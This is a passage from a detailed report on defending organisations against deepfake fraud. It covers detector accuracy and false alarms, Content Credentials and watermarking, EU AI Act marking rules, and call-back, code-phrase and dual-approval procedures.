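Most detectors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine items. A claim that a detector catches 95% of fakes therefore means little without its false alarm rate, the share of genuine items it wrongly flags as fake.

The most common kind of detector looks for traces of the generation process. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the models that make fakes often leave distinctive patterns in them. These patterns are accidental, unlike watermarks, which developers add on purpose. Engineers train a neural network on thousands of real and fake examples until it can tell them apart, and they don't have to specify what it should look for.

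The network may then learn the wrong thing. If every real clip in the training set came from a television studio, it can score well by recognising studios. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes much of the apparent progress in detection to such shortcuts. Even a network that has learned to recognise traces of forgery may miss those left by a newer generator. Compression can also remove faint traces, because phone networks and video apps save bandwidth by discarding detail that people rarely notice. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that, in one benchmark, simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors.

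Other detectors compare the lips with the sound. A speaker's lips close for "b", "p" and "m", so a mouth that stays open on those sounds suggests that someone has replaced the words. This method needs both a face and a voice. A genuine film with dubbed speech fails the test, and a poor connection can put a real caller's lips and voice out of sync. Models that generate picture and speech together will probably leave fewer mismatches.

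A third approach measures signs of a living body. Skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and software can sometimes recover a pulse from video of a face. It can also track blinking, eye movements and head movements. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues report accuracy from 50% to 96% for detectors based on facial and bodily features, and say these detectors need high-quality, high-resolution video, which an ordinary business call may not provide. Blinks and head movements are also weak evidence against a live face swap, because they come from the real person in front of the camera.

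On video calls, the caller's gaze is another clue. The person checking knows what is on the caller's screen, so software can estimate which part of it the caller is looking at. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* proposes using this to catch faces whose eyes don't move as they should. A real caller who keeps glancing at notes or a second monitor might also look suspicious.

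### Setting the caller a task

All these methods work only if the fake happens to contain a mistake. The alternative is to ask the caller to do something that the software handles badly, such as making an unexpected movement or sound.

*Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) developed this approach for phone calls. The caller has to perform a task within a time limit, and software checks whether the response sounds realistic, stays in the same voice, completes the task and comes in time. Without the check on the task, an impostor could evade detection by doing nothing. *PITCH* (2024) treats such tasks as a way to help ordinary detectors, because they make the flaws in a fake larger. It also reports that eight tasks tested on video with an earlier system, Gotcha, consistently degraded live fakes.

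The tasks disrupt newer face swaps less. Firc and colleagues found in October 2026 that the benefit depends on the task, and that some tasks add little or nothing to an ordinary detector.

They also tested whether response time alone could expose an impostor, and it reached an AUC of 0.732. AUC (also written AUROC), the usual measure of a detector, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Response time would therefore rank a fake session as more suspicious than a genuine one about 73% of the time. Part of the delay comes from the face-swap software and the virtual camera that feeds its output into the call, and faster computers will probably shorten that part. Honest callers with slow connections or bad hearing also respond late.

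A junior employee may also feel too awkward to ask the chief executive to pass a hand in front of their face. It would be easier if the company's software made the request on every sensitive call, so that nobody had to seem distrustful.

### From laboratory scores to real fakes

Detectors have long scored extremely well on researchers' test collections. One model listed in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) reached an AUC of about 99% on two collections, but 80% to 81% on a third with a wider range of fakes.

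*Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), was the first large test to combine video, audio and image fakes from real use. Social media users and users of a free checking service, many of them journalists, had flagged the material as possibly fake during 2024. It included 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Open-source detectors that had been close to perfect on their original tests did little better than guessing on this material. AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.43 for one audio detector, and from 0.96 to 0.63 for the best of the three video detectors.

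The average drop was 48% for audio and 45% for images. The paper reports a 50% drop for video, though the scores in its own table imply about 41%, and either drop would make an excellent detector nearly useless.

Commercial tools did better. The best accuracy was 89% on audio, 82% on images and 78% on video. Chandra and colleagues tested products from seven companies, including Reality Defender and Sensity, but their contracts prevented them from publishing which results belonged to which company. The audio result probably overstates the tools' accuracy. When the team couldn't trace a recording to its source, it labelled the recording fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed, so the detectors were partly scored against their own judgments.

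The test may also have been harder than everyday use, because people tend to submit material they can't judge for themselves. Chandra and colleagues estimate that human forensic analysts would get at least 90% right, but they base this on how often their own labellers agreed, and labellers can agree on a wrong answer. Analysts can also spend an hour looking for the original video, which nobody can do during a phone call.

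### Where detectors stand in 2026

Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces, on the AI-generated clips that had fooled their volunteers. The detectors scored between 0.76 and 0.94 on a newer collection of swapped and animated faces. On the AI-generated clips, the best scored 0.70, and the one that had scored 0.94 fell to 0.50. Another scored 0.14 on clips from Grok Imagine, meaning it usually rated the fake as more genuine than the real video.

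Old training data explains much of this. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a single new generator, its average score rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and it scored at least 0.93 on three commercial generators it had never seen. But retraining it on clips from a second generator barely helped, and using clips from a third made it worse. So a company running a detector can't assume that an update will improve it against every new fake. The test covered only the visual part of the clips and only detectors that anyone can download, so commercial products may do better.

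People and software often failed on different clips. The volunteers caught 76.5% of the Grok Imagine fakes, on which most of the detectors failed. On the clips that the volunteers could not tell from real footage, three of the detectors scored about 0.80 or higher. Using both people and software should therefore catch more fakes than using either alone. *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, which compared 200 people with 95 detectors, reaches the same conclusion. On ordinary mobile phone videos, the detectors were 53.7% accurate, close to chance, and people did clearly better.

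Free tools also make many errors. *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which professional investigators tried six of them on images. The forensic tools caught most fakes but also flagged many genuine pictures. The AI classifiers raised few false alarms but missed many fakes. The investigators' own judgement was better than any tool's.

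### What an alarm is worth

Even an excellent detector is of little use if it screens every call. Suppose that 1 call in 10,000 to a large company is fake, and that its detector catches 95% of fakes with a false alarm rate of 2%. Out of a million calls, 100 are fake and 999,900 are genuine. The detector flags 95 of the fakes and about 20,000 of the genuine calls. Only about 1 alarm in 210 is correct, so staff would soon stop paying attention to the alarms.

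Now suppose the company uses the same detector only on calls that ask for a large transfer, and that 1 in 20 of those is fake. Out of 10,000 such calls, 500 are fake and 9,500 are genuine. The detector flags 475 of the fakes and 190 of the genuine calls, so about 71% of the alarms are real. This share is higher than before because fakes are more common among these calls.

This invented detector is better than anything in Deepfake-Eval-2024. The best commercial audio tool there caught 84% of fakes, and its published scores imply a false alarm rate of roughly 7%. The listeners in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues can go into the same calculation, since they caught 60.8% of clones and wrongly suspected 32.6% of real voices:

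| Who or what raises the alarm | Fakes caught | False alarm rate | Real alarms if 1 call in 10,000 is fake | Real alarms if 1 call in 20 is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners tested by Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 33% | About 1 in 5,400 | 9% |
| Best commercial audio tool tested by Chandra and colleagues | 84% | About 7% | About 1 in 830 | 39% |
| Invented detector | 95% | 2% | About 1 in 210 | 71% |

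When 1 call in 20 is fake and an employee thinks a voice sounds artificial, the chance that the call is fake rises only from 5% to 9%. That is enough reason to make a phone call to check, but not to accuse anyone.

A call that raises no alarm is harder to interpret than one that does. In the transfer example, the detector passes 25 fakes and 9,310 genuine calls, so a call that raises no alarm still has about a 1 in 370 chance of being fake. For a payment the size of Fideuram's €95 million, the expected loss would be about €250,000 if none of the money were recovered. The 95% catch rate is also an average over many fakes. For fakes from a generator that is new to the detector, the rate could be close to zero without the company knowing.

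A detector is therefore a reasonable way to hold a payment for further checks but a poor way to approve one. It adds little if a company already confirms every large transfer through an independent channel. It may add more on calls that nobody would otherwise check, such as those asking the help desk for a new password, if fakes are common enough among them. It can also help analysts decide which of several hundred wartime videos to examine first, since a mistake there wastes a few minutes.

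Detection software also has to cover the channel the attacker uses. A voice detector would not have checked the text message that began the Fideuram fraud. Covering every phone a senior person uses would require software to monitor all their calls, and Barrington and colleagues point out that this raises serious privacy concerns.

Detectors also test only whether a voice is artificial, not whether the call is fraudulent. Some people who have lost their speech now talk through a clone of their own voice. A detector that flagged them would have correctly identified an artificial voice, but there would be no fraud, while a fraudster who was a skilled mimic would not be flagged.

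Finally, somebody has to act on the alarm, and people under pressure can ignore good information, as the planners in the NATO experiment reportedly did. The alarm is more likely to help if it automatically holds the payment until someone checks the request.

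## Marking media at the source: Content Credentials and watermarks

Detectors depend on flaws that a fake happens to contain. The alternative is to mark media when someone makes it, so that software can look for the mark later. Content Credentials are signed records, attached to a file, that describe where it came from and how it changed. They mostly help honest people show that their media is genuine. A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself, and it mostly helps AI companies recognise what their own software made.

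The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops the standard behind Content Credentials. Technology and media companies formed the coalition in 2021 to unite a project led by Adobe with one led by Microsoft and the BBC.

### From the camera to the viewer

Suppose a defence ministry records a statement by its minister on a camera that supports C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification. The camera computes a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the contents of the file. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same string, but changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different one.

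The camera stores the hash with other assertions, such as the camera model and the time of recording, and lists them all in a claim. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number kept inside the camera. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to produce one. The assertions, claim and signature together form the signed record, called a manifest.

The viewer also needs to know whose key it was. An approved company, called a certificate authority, issues a certificate that ties the public key to a name. Tauth Labs (2026), for example, announced in January that it had joined C2PA's list of approved issuers. An early version of the standard had a serious gap because checking software trusted certificates that people had issued to themselves. C2PA has since fixed this, according to *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency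 wrote with agencies in Australia, Canada and Britain.

A press officer then trims the pauses, adds subtitles and exports the video. The camera's hash no longer matches the file, so the editing software computes a new one and signs a second manifest, which lists the edits and refers back to the first. C2PA recommends adding a manifest only at significant points, such as creation and export, because each extra one makes the file harder to check.

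When someone opens the video, their software recomputes the video's hash and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the signature with the public key and confirms that the certificate came from an approved issuer. If everything matches, the viewer can see who signed the video and what the signer recorded about its history. The check works offline if someone has copied the certificates in advance, which matters on a military network with no internet connection.

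### One changed frame, or no record at all

If someone alters a single frame of the minister's video, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. The failure doesn't show which frame changed or whether the change mattered. The check also fails if a social network compresses the video for phones without signing a new record. A failed check is therefore a reason to look for the original, but it doesn't prove forgery.

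The forger can't repair the record without the ministry's private key. They could sign the altered video with their own certificate, and the signature would be valid, but the name on it wouldn't be the ministry's. A viewer who looks for the Content Credentials logo and ignores the name could still be fooled.

Deleting the record is easier. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that people can remove such metadata trivially and that software often strips it by accident. The video then plays as usual, and the viewer can't tell it from one that was never signed.

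"Durable" Content Credentials make the record easier to recover. The ministry adds a watermark that links to the record in its database. It also stores a visual fingerprint, a numerical summary of what the video looks like, which changes much less than a hash when someone compresses the file. If a copy turns up without its credentials, software can use either the watermark or the fingerprint to find the original.

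This could also help against deepfakes made from real footage, though not against videos that AI generated from scratch, which have no original to find. The 2025 deepfake of Pakistan's military spokesman making a false admission used footage of a real press conference, which Bellingcat's investigators had to trace. If the army had published that press conference with durable credentials, software might have found the original in seconds.

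### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that the file has not changed since. It doesn't show whether the signer's claims are accurate, whether the signer is trustworthy or what happened before the first signature, as TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* explains. A camera that signs its recordings would put a valid signature on footage of a deepfake playing on a screen.

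The equipment can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture it had not taken.

Content Credentials help people detect impersonation, but they are much less useful for detecting false statements. If a minister lies in a signed recording, the signature is still valid.

Signing everything also makes fakes harder to pass off as genuine, which is why the NSA guidance recommends it especially for senior officials. Some Russian commenters thought Zelensky had posted the surrender video himself and then changed his mind. If all his real videos had been signed, the lack of a signature on this one would have counted against that theory, but only for people who checked and who trusted a Ukrainian certificate.

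The same habit could make genuine evidence easier to dismiss. The agencies warn that people should not automatically distrust media that lacks a record, since its creator may have left the record out for privacy or own equipment that can't add one. But they also expect that the public may become suspicious of unsigned media once signing is common. Leaked recordings rarely come with a signature from the person recorded, so a politician like Mubarak Ardol in Sudan could point to the missing signature instead of merely blaming AI.

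Signed records can also expose people who need to stay anonymous. Masnick (2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS about a documentary film-maker who gives incriminating footage to reporters. Her editing software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it, and the record might reveal her as the source even though she never used AI.

### How software finds a mark that nobody can see

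A watermark can be invisible because software combines evidence from the whole picture to detect it. In an invented example, a picture has 512 by 512 pixels, or 262,144 in total, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. Software uses a secret random pattern to make half the pixels brighter by 1 and the other half darker by 1, which nobody would notice.

To test for the mark, software uses the same pattern to split the pixels into two halves and compares their average brightness. If pixels typically differ from the picture's average by about 50, the two halves of an unmarked picture will usually differ by about 0.2 through chance, while those of a marked picture will differ by about 2. This simple method is weak against cropping and rotation, which move the pixels out of line with the pattern.

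Google's SynthID solves this by training two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. In the image version, the encoder adds the mark by slightly changing a picture immediately after it is generated, while some other watermarking methods alter the generation process itself. The decoder checks whether a picture contains the mark. During training, software crops, compresses and otherwise edits the pictures before they reach the decoder, so the encoder learns to make marks that survive. A limit on visible changes keeps the encoder from simply making the mark stronger.

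The pattern depends on the picture, which makes it harder to copy a mark from one picture to another. Adding the mark after generation also lets Google use the same system for all its image generators. Gowal and colleagues report that the system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. A version for partner companies, SynthID-O, can also hide a 136-bit message, enough to identify the service or customer that made a picture.

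### How well the mark survives

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and seven other watermarks on 10,000 photographs. They applied 30 kinds of everyday edit, such as cropping, filters, added text and compression, and set each decoder's false alarm rate to an average of 0.1% under the strongest edits. WAM, a watermark from Meta, was the best of the others overall:

| What happened to the marked picture | SynthID-O found the mark | WAM found the mark |
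|---|---|---|
| No edit | 100% | 100% |
| Edits of random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| Edits at full strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several edits combined, at full strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

Google DeepMind was testing its own product, but the gap is large, and the paper's breakdown by type of edit shows some rivals doing slightly better on a few types. These figures are far better than those detectors achieve on real deepfakes, because the decoder has the easier task of finding a signal that someone deliberately put there.

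Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, a large platform's watermark detector would wrongly flag about 100,000 of every 100 million unmarked pictures as AI-made. Gowal and colleagues suggest letting the detector give no verdict in uncertain cases.

The 30 edits also represent ordinary use, not a determined attack. An attacker might use another AI model to redraw the picture and remove the mark. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make attacks difficult and expensive.

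An attacker might also add a watermark to genuine media. In a war, a government embarrassed by real footage of a strike could circulate a copy with a forged watermark and then claim that the footage was AI-made. One defence is to store fingerprints of everything a generator produces and accept a watermark only if the media also matches a stored fingerprint. This would expose a watermark copied onto unrelated footage, but it requires a very large database.

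### Why a missing mark is weak evidence

Suppose half the unverified clips circulating after a reported attack are fake, and 60% of the fakes carry a mark that software can find. If a clip has no mark, the chance that it is fake falls from 50% to about 29%. Like a detector's score, this could help a newsroom decide what to check first.

The calculation changes if the person making the fake wants to deceive an expert. They can choose a tool that adds no mark, or run freely available software on their own computer and switch the marking off. Their fake is as likely to be unmarked as a real video, so the chance that an unmarked video is fake stays at 50%. The missing mark is then no evidence either way, and it does harm if it reassures the viewer.

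Watermarks are therefore most useful against people who don't plan ahead. People who posted fakes about the 2026 Iran war to earn money from views, for example, may have used the most convenient generator. A group that spends months preparing to rob a bank has more reason to choose its tools carefully.

### Live calls and voice messages

Neither method helps much on a live call. Content Credentials normally describe a finished file, and a phone call doesn't produce one for the listener to inspect. Meeting software could sign video as it sends it, but an impostor's face-swap program feeds the altered picture into the meeting through a virtual camera. The software would then sign the fake as a faithful record of what the camera supplied.

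A voice-cloning service could watermark speech while generating it. Gowal and colleagues note that for audio, marking can run largely in parallel with generation. But the mark would help the person answering a call only if it survived the phone network, they had software that could recognise it, and the impostor was using a service that added it. The SynthID-O results are for still images, so they don't measure how well an audio mark would survive a phone line.

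A voice message is a file, so it could carry a signed record as well as a watermark. But the foreign minister who received a voicemail from someone posing as Marco Rubio would have learned little from a missing record unless the real Rubio always signed his voicemails. Forwarding a message can also remove its record. Keys that identify the caller address impersonation more directly than marks on the recording.

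A watermark could be more useful after a fraud than during one. If investigators have a copy of the message and its watermark contains a customer number, they could ask the company that runs the generator who the customer was.

### Who has adopted the marks

No single figure shows how much of the world's media carries a usable mark in late 2026. A chain of signed records breaks if any camera, program or website along the way fails to preserve it, so the number of companies that support the standard is a poor measure of how many records reach viewers.

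Several camera makers sell models that sign photographs, but most of those cameras lack a trusted timestamp, according to Camera Bits, a software company quoted in PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026). A timestamp from an outside service shows that the photograph was signed while the certificate was still valid. Camera Bits makes Photo Mechanic, which many press photographers use to sort and caption pictures. In February 2026, Photo Mechanic's support for the C2PA standard was still in development and had no release date.

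Google's Pixel 10 phone, released in 2025, signs photographs taken with its camera app. Apple is now also engaging with efforts to authenticate media, according to gen-ai.news' *Apple, Content Authenticity, and the War to Prove What’s Real* (2026).

C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated. That total combines Content Credentials, watermarks and users' own labels, so it doesn't show how often Content Credentials worked. It also counts only AI-made material, so it doesn't show how many genuine videos reach TikTok's users with a record of their origin.

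Broadcasters have a different reason to adopt the standard. The Japanese article *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義* (小寺, 2026), on Ukraine's public broadcaster, describes a shift from using Content Credentials to expose fakes towards using them to prove that real footage is real. It adds that Japanese broadcasters can't yet include these credentials in their over-the-air signal.

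Security agencies have encouraged organisations to start before the system is complete. The NSA guidance advises them to keep metadata intact at every stage and store originals in a read-only archive. It also suggests that governments and companies sign satellite pictures, perhaps by updating the software on equipment already in use. Analysts could then confirm that a picture had not changed since the provider signed it. This would be valuable in a crisis, although they would still have to interpret the picture correctly. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations*, later published by British and Canadian agencies, explains how organisations can keep a verifiable record of what they put online.

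### What European law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act turns voluntary marking into a legal duty. Providers, who supply AI systems, must mark AI-made audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Deployers, who use AI systems in their work, must tell people when they publish a deepfake. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

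The European Commission's definition of a deepfake covers objects, places and events as well as people, so it would include the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon.

These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers of generators already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The amendment did not delay the deployers' duty to label deepfakes, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The extension has now ended, as William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms, so the marking duty covers both old and new generators. The older systems included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, according to Dagens PS's *2 december*.

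A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Six independent experts drafted it, and the Commission released the final version on 10 June (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that prefer another method must show that it meets the legal requirements.

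According to DLA Piper (2026), the code's drafters found that no single technique was effective, interoperable, robust and reliable enough for content that might spread online. Providers therefore have to apply at least two layers to most content, starting with signed and timestamped metadata. A watermark can remain after someone strips the metadata.

Text is harder to mark because a short message has little room for a hidden signal. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark Claude's writing. But the code exempts the shortest texts from watermarking, according to an analysis that Dagens PS cites. The exemption could cover a brief WhatsApp message like the one that began the Fideuram fraud, even if AI had written it.

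The AI Act's labelling duty also doesn't apply to private individuals who use AI outside work, and fraudsters won't label their deepfakes to comply with it. Interia's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* reports that material generated before 2 August 2026 doesn't have to be marked retroactively. Basic photo editing and spelling correction are exempt.

The marking requirement should mainly affect companies with something to lose. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a provider that fails to mark its output risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower amount.

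Enforcement depends partly on national authorities, and some arrangements are unsettled. Sweden's telecoms regulator has the job of checking the marks only until 31 December 2026, Dagens PS reports. It will then merge into a new agency whose published instructions don't mention supervision under the AI Act.

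## Call-backs, shared secrets and second approvers

In July 2024, an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They mentioned a big acquisition, asked for discretion and promised a non-disclosure agreement from a lawyer. Then a caller with a convincing southern Italian accent phoned, posing as Vigna. He said he was using a different number because the matter was confidential, and that the deal might run into trouble over China and needed a currency hedge. To verify the caller's identity, the executive asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

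This account comes from Lepido's *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question* (2024), which relies on unnamed people familiar with the call. Ferrari declined to comment.

The question worked because the answer was recent and private, and a voice clone copies only a voice. But the executive was already suspicious, because the messages had come from an unfamiliar number and the caller's intonation sounded slightly mechanical. The case shows that such a question can settle a doubt, but not that people will ask one when they have no doubts. A fixed procedure doesn't rely on suspicion, because staff run the check on every large request.

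Three months earlier, an employee of the password manager company LastPass had received calls, texts and at least one voicemail over WhatsApp from someone impersonating the company's chief executive with a cloned voice. The employee ignored them and told the security team. According to *Attempted Audio Deepfake Call Targets LastPass Employee* (Kosak, 2024), the employee did so because the messages came from outside the company's normal channels and pressed for a quick response.

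The quality of the voice hardly mattered at LastPass, because the impersonator didn't use the company's normal channels. This defence depends on real executives keeping to those channels too. If the chief executive sends even a few genuine instructions by WhatsApp, staff will stop treating WhatsApp as a warning sign.

### Calling back on a number already on file

In a call-back, the employee ends the contact, looks up the supposed sender's number in the company's own records, calls it and describes the request. They hold the payment until the person who answers confirms the request.

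American agencies have repeatedly given this advice. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission told people who get a call from a supposed bank to hang up and call the bank's customer service number, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FCC issues warning about bank impersonation scams* (2026). In December 2025 the FBI advised people who get a message from someone they know well, but from a new number or app, to confirm the new details through a platform they have already verified.

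The call-back number has to come from a trusted source. In another notice, the FBI describes fraudsters who copied the website where Americans report internet crime to the bureau, then used deepfakes of a senior FBI leader to send people there. The bureau advises typing the site's address and avoiding sponsored search results, which it says imitators usually pay for. An employee who hurriedly searches the web for a lawyer's number faces the same danger.

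Attackers can also get false details into the company's records. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, reported on nine listed companies that had lost money to email fraud. Some of the fraudsters broke into suppliers' email accounts and asked for a change of bank details, as Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues explain in *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*. Purchasing staff passed the new details to the colleagues who kept the supplier records. A fraudster who got a new phone number into those records the same way would receive every later call-back. Staff should confirm a change of number by calling the old one.

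A successful call-back shows that whoever answers the number on file supports the request. The check fails if an attacker has taken over that phone line. Messaging a saved contact in an app is a weaker check, because anyone who has stolen the account will receive the message.

A call-back can also reach the wrong person. Matteo Feraboli, the head of anti-fraud at Intesa Sanpaolo, told finance managers in June 2026 that when the bank warns corporate clients about a fraud in progress, it rarely convinces them (*Intesa Sanpaolo's Cybersecurity and Digital Fraud (2026)*). The bank is calling the person who ordered the payment, who believes the payment is legitimate, as the chairman of the bank's subsidiary Fideuram did. The call needs to go to the person the attacker is impersonating.

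### Code phrases and private questions

A code phrase lets two people identify each other without ending the call. They agree on it in person, and later one asks the other for it before acting on a request. Families have begun to do this too. *Essential, Yet Overlooked (2026)* is an interview study on identity checks in American government services. One blind or low-vision participant described relatives agreeing on code words, without guidance from any institution, after fraudsters had phoned older people with fake family emergencies. Spoken codes suit people who can't use visual checks and have relied on recognising voices.

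Regulators recommend codes for businesses as well. The Monetary Authority of Singapore published a paper on deepfakes in September 2025, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes information paper on Cyber Risks Associated with Deepfakes* (2025). Reality Defender, a deepfake detection company, mentions code words and one-time passwords for sensitive business done by voice or video in its summary of the paper. *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations* (2023), by the NSA, FBI and CISA, had already suggested one-time PINs, known personal details or biometrics for live calls.

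A caller who gives the correct phrase has shown only that they know it. If 50 employees share one phrase and each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Using a separate phrase for each pair of people limits the damage from a leak. Who speaks first also matters, because an impostor can pose as a cautious executive and ask the employee to say the phrase.

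Private questions don't require anyone to store a secret, but an attacker may be able to find the answers. Birthplaces and old employers are often online, and someone who has broken into an executive's messages may know which book the executive recommended last week. Honest people also forget, so if an executive can't remember the book, staff should call back rather than accuse them of being an impostor.

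A one-time code expires quickly, so a code leaked earlier is useless. An attacker can still trick the real executive into revealing a fresh code and then read it to the employee. The FBI tells people never to give a login code to anyone by email, text or messaging app. Companies can use one-time codes and still follow that advice by having the executive enter the code only in the company's own system.

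An attacker may also try to avoid answering. The NSA describes a May 2023 attempt in which an impostor made a poor-quality WhatsApp call, then moved to a Teams meeting that seemed to show the impersonated executive in an office. The connection was bad there too, so the impostor suggested continuing by text and pressed for a wire transfer. The target grew suspicious and broke off contact. A bad line is a plausible excuse for not hearing a question, so staff need to treat an incomplete check as a failed one.

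### What a second approver adds

Under dual approval, a payment needs the consent of two authorised people. U.S. Bank advises companies to arrange payments so that no one person can request, approve and execute a transfer. Dual approval helps less if the same lie would deceive both approvers.

Suppose an attacker can fool each of two approvers 20% of the time. If the approvers' errors are independent, the attacker fools both 4% of the time (0.20 × 0.20). But their errors are usually related, because they read the same email and work under the same boss. The correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the approvers always make the same errors. If each approver's chance of error is *p*, the chance that the attacker fools both is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). When *p* is 20%, that is 4% plus *r* times 16%.

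| How the approvers' errors are related | Chance of fooling the second after fooling the first | Chance of fooling both |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (correlation 0) | 20% | 4% |
| Partly shared (correlation 0.5) | 60% | 12% |
| The second merely trusts the first (correlation 1) | 100% | 20% |

An attacker who tries this on 50 such companies could expect to succeed at 2, 6 or 10 of them, even though all 50 have the same written rule. A second approver who merely trusts the first adds no protection, and neither does a third who merely trusts the second.

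If the second approver is instead a lawyer supplied by the attacker, the lawyer always says yes, so the fraud succeeds whenever the attacker fools the employee, which is 20% of the time. It may succeed more often, because the lawyer also reassures the employee. If a call from the lawyer raises the employee's chance of being fooled to 30%, the company would be safer if the employee consulted nobody.

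The trick is older than voice cloning. In some of the SEC's nine cases, fraudsters posing as executives by email referred finance staff to an "outside attorney", an accomplice who usually used the name of a real lawyer at a real firm. Together, the nine companies lost nearly $100 million that they never recovered, according to Downes and colleagues.

The impostor posing as the lawyer can also deceive a genuine second approver. If the finance director and a colleague each ring the number in the original email, both will reach the impostor. The colleague should start from the request itself, find the lawyer's number separately and decide before hearing the director's opinion.

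### How often people really check

Good figures on how often finance staff follow these rules are hard to find. Many hospitals have a similar rule, which requires two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it, and hospitals have measured compliance for years.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), a randomised trial with 82 nurses at two children's hospitals. The researchers planted errors in simulated medication rounds. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs told to check separately caught 77.7%. Using a second nurse added about five minutes per set of medicines.

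A single nurse missed 33.7% of the errors, so two nurses checking independently should both have missed about 11.4%. The pairs missed 22.3%, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the two nurses' misses. Some of the shortfall came from reduced effort, not shared mistakes. Nurses with under five years' experience caught more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first checker in a pair, probably because they relied on the colleague. Pairs of these nurses did no better than one nurse. Among experienced nurses, pairs caught 82.5% of the errors and single nurses caught 63.2%, which gives a correlation of roughly 0.2.

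In everyday work, the two checks are rarely independent. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021) covers 3,563 doses that required a double-check at a children's hospital. Nurses checked 36 of them (1.0%) independently. For 92.5%, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the result, such as the dose they had just worked out. For these required checks, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors.

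Fraud may be harder for a second approver to catch than a wrong dose is for a second nurse, because a fraudster can call the approver with an explanation. But large transfers to unfamiliar accounts are much rarer than doses of medicine, so checking them is less likely to become routine.

The SEC's cases suggest that companies have a similar gap between rules and practice. White & Case's *Stop Payment* reports that many of the frauds succeeded because staff did not follow existing controls. Many employees did not question requests, even ones that clearly fell outside their jobs.

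People skip second checks for ordinary reasons. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, emergencies and the lack of a free colleague made nurses less likely to double-check. Some junior nurses were afraid of annoying senior ones or seeming to question their expertise.

Telling people to check more often may not help. After one neonatal unit in that review introduced lectures, posters and a written procedure, the share of doses for which nurses had a colleague check their calculations fell from 79% to 5%, mainly because no second nurse was free. At an American children's hospital, the rate of infusion pump checks rose from 0% to 90% after the hospital built them into its electronic records and the pause before each procedure, and added training and weekly feedback. Staff caught four programming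 errors, and few procedures started late.

A company's equivalent is payment software that won't release a large transfer until a second person has recorded a call-back and the number they rang. Staff could still enter a call they never made, so someone has to check a sample of entries against the phone records.

With a correlation of 0.5, an attacker who fools a single approver 20% of the time fools both 12% of the time. If staff skip the second approval for a quarter of payments, the attacker's overall success rate rises to 14% (0.75 × 12% + 0.25 × 20%). The true figure is probably higher, because an attacker can make a payment look like the urgent kind for which staff skip the check.

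### Delays and limits

A company can hold every large payment to a new account for a day, however convincing the request. At Intesa Sanpaolo, Feraboli advised stopping to think before acting on anything unusual. A mandatory delay is more reliable, because an employee who believes a deal is collapsing may not feel able to pause.

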